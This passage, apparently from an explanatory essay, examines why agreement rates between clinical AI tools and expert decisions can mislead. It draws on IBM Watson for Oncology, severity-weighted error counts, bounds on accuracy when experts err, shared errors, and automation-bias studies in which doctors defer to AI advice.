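IBM knew of errors that the published rates did not reveal. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* summarises a 2018 STAT report on internal IBM slides from 2017. Company specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while IBM was promoting Watson to hospitals. According to the slides, the errors were largely due to training on a small number of invented cases. Morris (2018), writing in Fortune, notes that no patients were harmed and that IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date. The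 reports don't give a rate for these errors, so they can't show that Watson was more dangerous than the doctors it advised. But a hospital that knew only Manipal's 90% agreement rate could not tell what kinds of mistakes made up the other 10%.

Manipal ended its contract in December 2018, and IBM shelved Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell many of its health data and software products to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, according to AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*. Lohr attributes the failure of IBM's cancer projects to messy patient data and to products that were not useful or flexible enough. High agreement had not made Watson useful. At a Florida hospital, according to the STAT investigation, it recommended chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen.

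### Weighing errors by their harm

Even with a strict matching rule and a perfect expert, an agreement rate counts errors without weighing them. The Bangkok panel used the same word, "unacceptable", for a rectal cancer treatment that had gone out of date and for a lung cancer drug that put the patient at risk of bleeding. A regulator who wants to distinguish such errors can estimate the expected harm:

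expected harm = sum of (frequency × severity) over all types of error

Frequency is how often a type of error occurs, for example per 1,000 cases. Severity is the average harm per error, allowing for the chance that someone, such as a pharmacist, catches the error in time.

Suppose two systems each review 1,000 cases, and a perfect expert disagrees with each of them ten times. System E makes ten needless referrals to a specialist. System F makes eight needless referrals and misses two dangerous drug interactions. In the table, a needless referral counts as one unit of harm, and a missed interaction is assumed to be 100 times as bad.

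| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Needless referrals | 10 | 8 |
| Missed dangerous interactions | 0 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 99% | 99% |
| Expected harm | 10 | 208 |

By this estimate, System F does about 20 times as much harm as System E. Two errors account for 200 of System F's 208 units of harm, but correcting them would raise its agreement rate by only 0.2 percentage points. A developer trying to maximise agreement would gain four times as much by eliminating the eight needless referrals.

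### Patients in small groups

An overall rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group of patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have kidney disease, and an AI agrees with the expert on 70% of them and on 99.5% of everyone else. That makes 15 disagreements in the small group and about five among the other 950, so overall agreement is 98%. Patients with kidney disease are 60 times as likely as the others to receive a decision the expert disagrees with.

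The worst-case calculation for hazard cases also works for groups of patients. If the AI agrees with experts in 98% of 1,000 cases, there are 20 disagreements. All 20 could fall in a group of 50 patients, which would lower agreement in that group to 60%. In a group that makes up 2% of patients or less, the AI could disagree with the experts every time.

The Manipal results have a version of this problem. Hagen reports an overall agreement rate of 90%, with nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. The three figures cannot all come from the same count, because an overall rate has to lie between the rates of its parts. The two lower figures fit the 73% from before the second look if about a fifth of the cancers had spread. The 90% rate apparently includes the board's changes of mind, while the subgroup rates do not.

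IBM argues in its post that "Watson wasn't wrong" in the complex cases, and that clinicians had often overridden well-supported recommendations because of a patient's individual circumstances. That is plausible, since the best-supported treatment doesn't suit everyone. However, IBM had counted the rise in agreement as evidence for Watson. If low agreement isn't evidence against Watson, no result of the study could have counted against it.

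The Bangkok study shows why a low subgroup rate needs a closer look. Breast cancer that had spread to other organs (stage IV) accounted for 23 of the 313 pairs, and both treatments were acceptable in only 39% of those, compared with 70% overall. But the panel rejected Watson's option in 11 of them and the clinicians' in ten, so these patients were difficult for both. Among 21 pairs for stage IV colon cancer, the panel rejected seven of Watson's options and only one of the clinicians' treatments, so the problem was mainly with Watson's options, at least by the standard of the hospital's own practice. The numbers are small, but an overall rate would have shown neither pattern.

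In New Jersey, seven of the 88 cases accounted for 59% of the disagreements with Watson, and five of those seven patients were 66 or older. According to McNamara and colleagues, oncologists had noticed in earlier testing that Watson suggested more aggressive treatment for older women than the hospital preferred. Somashekhar and colleagues also found lower agreement for most age groups over 45 than for younger patients. A hospital with many elderly patients should therefore expect more disagreements than the published average.

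### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is a harmful or inappropriate action, such as renewing a drug that the patient should have stopped. An error of omission is a failure to take a needed action, such as not ordering an overdue kidney test. The two need separate counts, partly because a matching rule that compares only the main decision misses most omissions.

Omissions are also harder for a supervising doctor to spot, because a wrong drug appears on the screen and a missing test does not. Wu and colleagues observe in their paper on the NOHARM benchmark that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks identical to a complete one.

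Developers could reduce omissions by having the AI recommend every possible test and referral, but this would increase errors of commission. Wu and colleagues track this trade-off with precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall, the share of needed actions that the AI recommended. In both measures, severe errors carry more weight than moderate ones, and moderate errors more than mild ones. Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision, so they left out needed actions more than they recommended inappropriate ones.

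### Studies that grade errors by severity

Wu and colleagues' study is the most detailed recent attempt to grade clinical AI errors. Its estimates of severe harm depend on how the researchers built their list of possible actions. For each case, they asked eight language models to suggest good and bad actions. Physicians, with help from language models, condensed the 17,278 suggestions into the final list. Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's scores. A program compared each AI system's free-text answer with the list.

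That program was strict and often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without mentioning them in a written reply to a colleague. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, but for these reasons that share may be somewhat higher than what patients would experience. The total number of severe errors is nonetheless conservative, because an error counted as severe only if the raters were unanimous.

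The 2026 version of the study adds 1,000 variants of the cases, with changes that physicians judged irrelevant to the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants. A system can therefore perform well on one description of a patient and make an error on another that calls for the same treatment. The newer version also evaluates four commercial tools that look up medical sources before answering. As a group, these had the lowest error rates and did better than the four best general-purpose models.

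*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study, scores harm from omissions separately from harm from commissions, with omissions scored from 0 to 4. In ten of its "golden hour" scenarios, which involve the first critical period of an emergency, GPT-5.2's omission scores average 0.7. In nine scenarios about harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour less dangerous, they average 1.8, and one answer scored 4. Claude Opus averaged 0.5 and 0.7 in the same two groups. Most of these scores come from a single answer per scenario, so small differences between models mean little. But a single average would have hidden that GPT-5.2's omissions were much more harmful in the harm reduction scenarios than in the golden hour ones.

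Other researchers sort answers more simply, into safe and unsafe. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues, who put 222 patient questions to four models and found 5% to 13% of the responses unsafe. The rates in these studies are not comparable because the researchers used different questions and set different thresholds for harm.

*No-Harm-Jury* proposes having a panel of language models rate the harm, since physicians' ratings are slow and expensive. This could make it practical to grade thousands of errors, but someone would first have to check the panel's ratings against physicians'. A high overall agreement rate would again be weak evidence that the panel recognises the rare severe errors.

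### The objection that severity is subjective

The agreement rate gives every error the same weight, which is itself a judgement about severity, and one few doctors would defend if a developer stated it openly. Severity weights also depend on judgement. Doctors can disagree about how much worse a missed drug interaction is than a needless referral, and critics can reasonably complain that the weights replace an objective count with somebody's opinion.

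Many comparisons don't require exact weights. System E does less harm than System F as long as a missed dangerous interaction is worse than a needless referral, by any amount. The weights matter when one system makes more errors than another but milder ones. Suppose System G makes 40 needless referrals in 1,000 cases and misses no interactions. Its agreement rate is 96%, three points below System F's. If w is the harm of a missed interaction relative to a needless referral, System F's expected harm is 8 + 2w and System G's is 40, so System G does less harm when w is above 16. A regulator then only has to decide whether a missed interaction is more than 16 times as bad as a needless referral, and can ask doctors and patients directly.

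Researchers can also make the ratings more reliable, but evidence of reliability needs the same scrutiny as any other agreement rate. Wu and colleagues report that their physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. Three ratings counted as agreement if they were within two points of one another on the nine-point scale. This rule is established for such panels but loose, so the 95.5% can include actions that the physicians rated differently. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and mostly reflect practice at academic hospitals.

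The objection still has some force because patients differ in what they want to avoid. The IBM post describes a woman with cancer who wanted the best treatment that would not cause hair loss or nausea, because her daughter's wedding was a month away. A panel of oncologists might rate those side effects as mild. No single set of weights will suit every patient, so a developer that publishes a weighted score should also publish the number of errors of each type, with separate counts for omissions and commissions and for each of the main patient groups. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can then recalculate the score with their own.

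## When the expert is wrong

A doctor who is right about 90% of renewal requests will disagree with a perfect AI on the other 10%, so the perfect AI gets an agreement rate of 90%. An AI that copied all of the doctor's decisions, including the mistakes, would score 100% and be wrong in 10% of cases.

### The ceiling on agreement

When a decision has only two options, such as renew or hold, the AI and the expert agree if both are right or both are wrong. Call the AI's accuracy a and the expert's accuracy e. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to err on the requests the expert gets wrong than on any others. Then:

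agreement = a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

If an expert and an AI are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time (both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time). Agreement rises to 86% if the AI is 95% accurate, and reaches its maximum of 90% if the AI is always right. If a developer reports an agreement rate above the expert's own accuracy, the errors can't be independent, and the AI must be making some of the same mistakes as the expert.

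### What 97% agreement leaves open

We can set limits on the AI's accuracy without assuming independence. Suppose an AI and an expert agree on 970 of 1,000 requests, and the expert is right on 950. They disagree on the other 30, and the expert is wrong on 50. If each request has only two options, exactly one of them is right each time they disagree.

- At best, the AI is right in all 30 disagreements. These account for 30 of the expert's 50 errors. The other 20 must be among the requests on which the two agreed, so the AI made those errors too. Its error rate is 2%.
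- At worst, the expert is right in all 30 disagreements. The AI then has 30 errors of its own and shares all 50 of the expert's, which makes 80, or 8%.

For the general formula, let A be the agreement rate and w the share of all cases in which the two disagree and the AI is right. Start with the expert's errors, subtract the ones the AI avoided, and add the ones it made alone:

AI error rate = (1 − e) + (1 − A − w) − w

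The AI's error rate is lowest when w is as large as possible. But w can't exceed the share of disagreements (1 − A) or the share of expert errors (1 − e). At the smaller of these two limits, the error rate is |A − e|. The error rate is highest when w is zero, which gives (1 − e) + (1 − A). The AI's accuracy therefore lies between |A + e − 1| and 1 − |A − e|. The absolute value in the lower bound matters only when A + e is below 1, because w can't be zero if the disagreements outnumber the cases the expert got right.

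| Agreement with a 95%-accurate expert | Lowest possible AI error rate | Highest possible AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 95% | 0% | 10% |
| 97% | 2% | 8% |
| 99% | 4% | 6% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

As agreement rises above 95%, the range of possible error rates for the AI narrows toward the expert's own error rate. The worst case improves, but the best case gets worse, so a developer can't show that an AI is better than its experts by getting it to agree with them more.

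In the 97% row, the AI and the expert are both wrong on at least 20 requests in 1,000. If 30 of the requests are hazard cases, all 20 of these shared errors could be hazard cases that both renewed, and someone checking only the disagreements would miss them.

The calculation also requires the expert's accuracy, which is usually unknown. If that accuracy could be anything from 90% to 99%, an agreement rate of 97% is consistent with an AI error rate anywhere from zero to 13%.

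*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree on a test can't both have a perfect score, while two who agree on every answer could have any shared score, including zero.

### How often experts disagree

Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each read 60 breast biopsy slides. Their diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis, which three specialists had agreed on, 75% of the time. They matched it for 96% of the invasive cancers but only 48% of the slides with atypia, which are abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. The slides were harder to classify than most biopsies. With the usual mix of biopsies from American women in their fifties, the same pathologists would match the specialists about 92% of the time. The three specialists themselves had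 been unanimous on only 75% of the slides before they met to discuss the rest.

The rate at which human experts agree with each other is a fairer benchmark for an AI than 100% agreement. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, ChatGPT-4, now an old model, matched a tumour board's decision on radiotherapy in 76% of 101 cases. A specialist who decided independently matched the board in about 90%, so the model trailed the specialist by about 14 percentage points. This comparison doesn't measure how often the board was right.

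Psychiatrists differ far more when they judge what an AI should say to someone in distress. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute group practice session, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor reliability.

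The psychiatrists disagreed more about the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, where the ratings deviated from their average by 0.60 and 0.57 points. The deviation was also 0.60 for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, and it was lowest, at 0.46, for answers about ADHD. These differences are modest on a five-point scale, but ideally experts would agree most when lives are at stake.

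Some of the low reliability may be due to the chatbots. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation falls when the rated items are much alike, and four capable models may well have written similar answers. But similar answers can't explain the scores for "boundaries", meaning how well an answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because they wanted the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it enough if the answer suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. When that psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, which averages to a 3, a score neither would have defended.

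### Low agreement and better advice at Cedars-Sinai

If experts are often wrong, an AI can have a low agreement rate and still give better advice than they do. The best evidence comes from a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, and the technology company K Health. K Health's AI interviews each patient by chat, reads their medical records, and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video.

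Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, examined 461 of these visits from the summer of 2024, most of them for coughs, sore throats and urinary infections. The AI and the doctor counted as agreeing only if they chose the same group of diagnoses, the same drug and dose, the same types of test and the same kind of referral. They agreed in 262 visits, or 56.8%.

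Four experienced physicians then reviewed the decisions in all 199 mismatches and a random 85 of the 262 matches, with at least two physicians scoring each of these visits. The study therefore avoids the main fault of the Watson study at Manipal, where the board rechecked only the disagreements. Zeltzer and colleagues weighted the scores to represent all 461 visits.

| Reviewers' rating | AI's advice | Doctor's decision |
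|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The reviewers scored the AI higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor higher in 11.3%. The AI's advantage was largest for urinary symptoms (41% against 9%), where doctors often treated a recurrent infection without ordering a urine test. Doctors did better when the patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, and they sent fewer people to an emergency department unnecessarily. Someone who treated the 56.8% agreement rate as a measure of accuracy would have rejected a system whose advice the reviewers preferred overall.

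Several limitations weaken the result somewhat. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the reviews. The reviewers could tell which recommendation came from the AI because it had a different format. They also disagreed with each other often enough that 114 of the 199 mismatches needed a third reviewer. Nobody followed up the patients. The sample excludes 133 visits in which the AI withheld advice because it was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care, so the ratings apply only to cases in which the system was confident. The difference in potentially harmful decisions could easily be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The ten-point gap in optimal ratings is harder to dismiss, though a modest preference for the AI among reviewers could explain part of it.

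### Shared errors

In Zeltzer and colleagues' study, reviewers rated both the AI's advice and the doctor's decision as potentially harmful in 1.8% of visits. If the two had erred independently, the product of their separate rates (2.8% × 4.6%) would be about 0.13% of visits, or less than one visit in the whole sample. The confidence interval for the 1.8% runs from 0.8% to 4.4%, but even the lower end is about six times what independence predicts. In most of the visits where the AI's advice was potentially harmful, the doctor's decision was too, so comparing them would not have revealed a safer option.

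The doctors at Cedars-Sinai could see the AI's suggestions if they scrolled down, so some may have copied its errors. Copying was impossible in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where an AI produced diagnoses in the background of 120 simulated consultations and the doctors never saw them. The AI was wrong in 47 consultations, and in 19 of those (40%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. Coincidence would rarely produce such matches when there are many possible diagnoses. Some cases have misleading symptoms that can point both a doctor and an AI towards the same wrong disease.

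Training is another source of shared errors, because many systems learn by predicting what experts decided in past cases. If doctors routinely renew a certain drug without checking the patient's kidneys, the training data record those renewals as correct, and the system learns to approve similar ones.

Not every expert mistake carries over in this way. Suppose each doctor is wrong on 10% of requests. On 4% of requests, all the doctors make the same mistake because they share a misconception. The other 6% are individual slips, which fall on different requests for each doctor. An AI trained on thousands of decisions by many doctors could learn the common practice without the slips. It would be 96% accurate, more accurate than any of the doctors, and would agree with each of them 94% of the time. In every disagreement, the AI would be right and the doctor wrong, while all of the AI's errors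 would count as agreement.

### What "ground truth" means

AI developers call their reference labels the ground truth. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) point out in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* that the term generally means information known to be true from objective evidence, but in AI it means the data an algorithm learns from. In medical imaging, those data are often radiologists' opinions.

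For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how radiology managers at a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools. The tools measured brain tumours, estimated children's bone age, looked for breast cancer on mammograms and ultrasound images, and sorted chest X-rays by urgency. All five had high reported accuracy against expert labels. The managers checked the labellers' credentials and were satisfied, but when they tried the tools on their own hospital's images, none met expectations.

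Part of the disappointment may have come from judging the tools against different experts. The hospital graded each tool mainly against its own radiologists' labels, so a poor result could mean that the tool was bad or that the hospital's radiologists and the developers' experts had different standards. After the bone age tool did badly, one manager wondered whether the developers had used different standards from the hospital's. Radiologists estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in an atlas, but there is more than one atlas, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. The brain tumour tool is easier to judge because it marked part of the patient's scalp as tumour, which no standard would allow.

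Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that a label records an expert's answer but not how the expert reached it. Radiologists who are unsure about a mammogram look at other images and the patient's history, or ask for a biopsy. A tool trained on only the mammogram and the final label gets none of this. A high score against such labels is therefore little evidence of how well the tool handles cases in which the radiologist would have wanted more information.

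### Blinded panels

A developer can reduce the effect of individual mistakes by having several experts decide each case. The panel is blinded if its members decide without seeing the AI's answer or one another's. If three experts are each 90% accurate and err independently, their majority will be correct in 97.2% of cases (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). A perfect AI would agree with the panel's majority at that rate, but with a single expert only 90% of the time.

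The gain shrinks when the experts share misconceptions. If 4 percentage points of each doctor's 10% error rate are mistakes that all doctors make, as in the example above, the majority is still wrong about 5% of the time, because voting removes most of the slips but none of the shared mistakes. An AI trained on doctors' decisions would probably repeat those shared mistakes, which make up nearly four-fifths of the panel's remaining errors. Choosing members with different training or from different hospitals, or giving them information that the original doctor lacked, can help.

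Panels also take a lot of time. The reviews at Cedars-Sinai took about 20 minutes per case, so Zeltzer and colleagues had only a third of the matching visits reviewed. The reviewers' final scores agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.76, but they recorded those scores after discussing the cases on which they had differed most. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, so a developer who uses a panel should publish the members' first, independent decisions as well as the final labels.

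### Estimating accuracy without the truth

Statisticians can also estimate accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. A latent-class model treats the truth as a hidden variable and estimates each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several raters. The model has too many unknowns with two raters, but three can be enough.

The simplest version assumes that the raters err independently and that each is equally accurate on hazard cases and routine ones. Define a rater's skill as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The ceiling formula then takes a shorter form:

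2 × agreement − 1 = first rater's skill × second rater's skill

Suppose an AI agrees with each of two doctors 86% of the time, and the doctors agree with each other 82% of the time. The left-hand side is 0.72 for each pair that includes the AI and 0.64 for the two doctors. Multiplying the AI's two figures and dividing by the doctors' figure cancels the doctors' skills and leaves the square of the AI's:

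AI's skill² = 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64 = 0.81

The AI's skill is 0.9, so its accuracy is 95%. Each doctor's accuracy is 90%. The AI agrees with each doctor more often than the doctors agree with each other, which under the model indicates that the AI is the best of the three.

This reasoning fails when raters share errors. The AI that has learned only the doctors' shared misconceptions is 96% accurate. It agrees with each doctor 94% of the time, and the doctors agree with each other 88.75% of the time. From these agreement rates, the same calculation estimates the AI's accuracy at 99.98%, because it treats the shared mistakes, which no rater disagreed with, as correct answers. More complex statistical models can allow for correlated errors, but they need more raters or further assumptions that nobody can check without some known answers.

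Corrada-Emmanuel makes no assumption about how errors are related, and gets a weaker but certain result. His method lists every combination of scores that is logically possible given how often each rater used each label. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could choose the first, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel could prove from the two sets of totals alone that at least one of the graders was right less than about 46% of the time on at least one of the three labels. Human experts' labels later put GPT-4's accuracy on ties at about 14%. The method can show that a grader is inaccurate without a human checking any answers, but it can't identify which one. It also can't certify that a system is safe, since two raters with identical answers might both be wrong.

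### Outcomes in place of opinions

Some expert opinions can be checked later against facts. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, and a CT scan can show a pneumonia that was hard to see on an X-ray. According to figures that Lebovitz and colleagues cite, US radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram. If the radiologist's reading is the reference label, an AI that misses the same cancers is scored as correct on them. If the label is whether cancer was diagnosed within the following year or two, those cases count as errors for both the radiologist and the AI.

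However, outcomes are slow to arrive and often incomplete. The hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed used one radiologist's judgement as the label for most cases when it evaluated its two breast cancer tools, and added biopsy results or a three-month follow-up where they existed. Three months is too short for many missed cancers to become apparent. For the brain tumour and bone age tools, there was no absolute measure of correctness. In many fields, the decision also determines whether anyone observes the outcome, as when a judge keeps a defendant in jail.

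The outcome of a single case doesn't prove whether the decision was right. A patient may have a stroke after a sound renewal, and another may take a dangerous combination of drugs for a year without harm. Over thousands of patients the effects of chance average out, so outcomes are better for comparing two ways of deciding than for grading single decisions. For a prescription system, a practical compromise is to label each case with facts discovered later, such as an abnormal blood test or an allergy recorded elsewhere, and have a panel judge whether the renewal was right given what the system could have known.

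### When consensus is the only standard

Defenders of agreement rates can reply that many decisions have no underlying correct answer. No test can establish how a chatbot should answer a person who mentions suicide, or whether a mild side effect justifies changing a drug that works. In such cases, a good decision may just be one that good practitioners endorse, and it makes little sense to call the experts wrong without a standard that overrides their judgment. The defenders are right about these cases, and the bounds on accuracy don't apply here because they hold only when there is a correct answer.

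A typical agreement rate compares the AI with whatever one doctor did in one appointment, perhaps in a hurry, so it doesn't measure expert consensus. Doctors' habits can also differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Some of the doctors at Cedars-Sinai prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, which clinical guidelines advise against, and the physicians who reviewed those decisions marked them down. If expert consensus is the standard, the developer has to show that one exists by asking several experts independently and reporting how often they agree.

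Sometimes there is no single correct answer. The three psychiatrists all had defensible reasons for their ratings. One put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and the third about whether the answer suited the person's culture and circumstances. If two psychiatrists find an answer to a suicidal person acceptable and the third thinks it dangerous, a majority label records the answer as safe and omits the third psychiatrist's reasons, which may be the most useful information in the evaluation. Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should keep such disagreements in the data instead of averaging them. A developer could report how many of an AI's decisions all the experts would accept, how many only some would, and how many none would.

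## When the expert has already seen the AI's answer

An expert's decision is an independent check on an AI only if the AI did not influence it. In many evaluations, experts see the AI's output before they decide. Clinicians in Doctronic's telehealth study, for example, received the AI's notes before they saw the patient. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, can then lead experts to agree with the AI when they would have decided differently alone.

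### How adoption inflates the numbers

Suppose reviewers simply adopt the AI's answer in a share r of cases. In the rest they decide for themselves and agree with the AI at a rate A0, which is the rate an independent comparison would have given. Then:

measured agreement = r + (1 − r) × A0

If A0 is 80% and r is 75%, measured agreement is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80, or 95%. Disagreements fall from 20 to 5 in every 100 cases, even though the AI hasn't changed. A reader who knows only the 95% can't calculate A0, because very different systems could have produced that figure.

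| Share of cases in which reviewers adopt the AI's answer | Independent agreement behind a measured 95% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% |

Adoption distorts sensitivity too. Suppose the AI from the earlier example, which agreed with a doctor on 970 of 1,000 renewal requests, held only 20 of the 40 that the doctor would have held and needlessly held another ten. If the doctor sees its answers first and adopts 80% of those she would have disagreed with, she renews 16 of the 20 hazard cases that the AI renewed, and these count as correct renewals. She also goes along with eight of the ten needless holds, and these count as caught hazards. Six disagreements remain, so agreement is 99.4%. The AI appears to have caught 28 of 32 hazard cases, so its measured sensitivity is 87.5% when it should be 50%.

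### Labels made with the AI's help

Diagnostic researchers have long known of a related problem called incorporation bias, in which the reference standard includes the result of the test under study. If doctors diagnose a disease partly from a blood test, and researchers then compare the test with those diagnoses, it will look more accurate than it is.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the size of the effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, the workers labelled the themes in 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When the workers could see GPT-4's proposals, the overlap rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented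 them. By the formula above, r is roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

When the human labelers had seen GPT-4's suggestions, its score against their labels, on a measure that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, though its own labels were the same in both comparisons. Taking the majority label from five people didn't prevent this, because all five had seen the same suggestions. The suggestions also changed how the labels described the conversations. For example, people applied "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes when they worked unaided and to 19 when they had help. The labelers were crowd workers doing a subjective task, and specialists may hold to their own views more firmly.

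*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of an AI that scores teaching videos, has incorporation bias in the strict sense because one researcher settled the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary. The AI's scores differed from those reference scores by an average of 0.55 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.85 points from the consensus of 12 experts who had not seen its output.

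Some of that gap may be real improvement in the labels. For example, the AI flagged an error that all 12 experts had missed, in a video on meiosis that put DNA replication in the wrong phase. But Dong and colleagues also ran their system on a different language model. This second version did about as well as the first against the experts' consensus (0.87), but much worse against the researcher's scores (1.00). The researcher had apparently read only the first version's commentary. If that commentary had simply made the scores more accurate, the second version should probably have come closer to them too. Dong and colleagues sensibly treat the AI-free consensus as the main comparison.

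### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually measure automation bias by deliberately giving experts wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the usual scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggested ratings from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

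The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so these gaps reflect both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the percentages to clinical practice, because no real AI was involved. A hospital would presumably stop trusting a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

A study published in July 2026 tested how a commercial AI tool's own mistakes affected people reading mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 cases unaided, and again with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They missed the same cancers as the AI about 29% of the time when they couldn't see its answer, and about 61%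 of the time when they could. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter looks at these images when readers used the AI.

The same readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 cases in which the AI had raised a false alarm, up from 21%. So they questioned the AI more readily when it flagged a case than when it didn't. If doctors who review prescription renewals behave similarly, they will catch many needless holds but let through the hazard cases that the AI approved. A single r for all cases would then understate the problem.

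AI training does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the doctors could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

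Wrong advice from humans can also mislead experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all of the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. A second doctor who reads the first doctor's decision before giving an opinion is therefore not an independent reviewer either.

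In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. For each question, they then saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. By the study's counts, their agreement with the AI was somewhere between 64% and 70% before they saw its answers and between 78% and 87% afterward.

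Most of this extra agreement improved the answers, because the doctors corrected 110 mistakes. But in 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the correct answer. Doctors did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did. These groups are small and the citations were not randomly assigned, but the result counts against the common assumption that a doctor who can check the sources will catch the errors.

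Other studies report far less harm. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, doctors made 1,680 diagnoses before and after seeing a model's answer. They corrected 435 and never changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 0.2% of observations. The rate was about 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathologists judged whether more than a quarter of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They changed their first answer to match the AI's 67 times in 560, and 38 of those changes were mistakes.

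These results are reassuring for doctors who use such tools, but the rates are calculated over all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Chanda and colleagues' doctors were misled into giving up a correct answer in 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%. When a wrong AI contradicted a doctor's correct answer, the doctor gave it up 35% of the time. The 35% is the relevant figure for someone who relies on reviewers to expose an AI's errors.

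### When the AI gathers the facts

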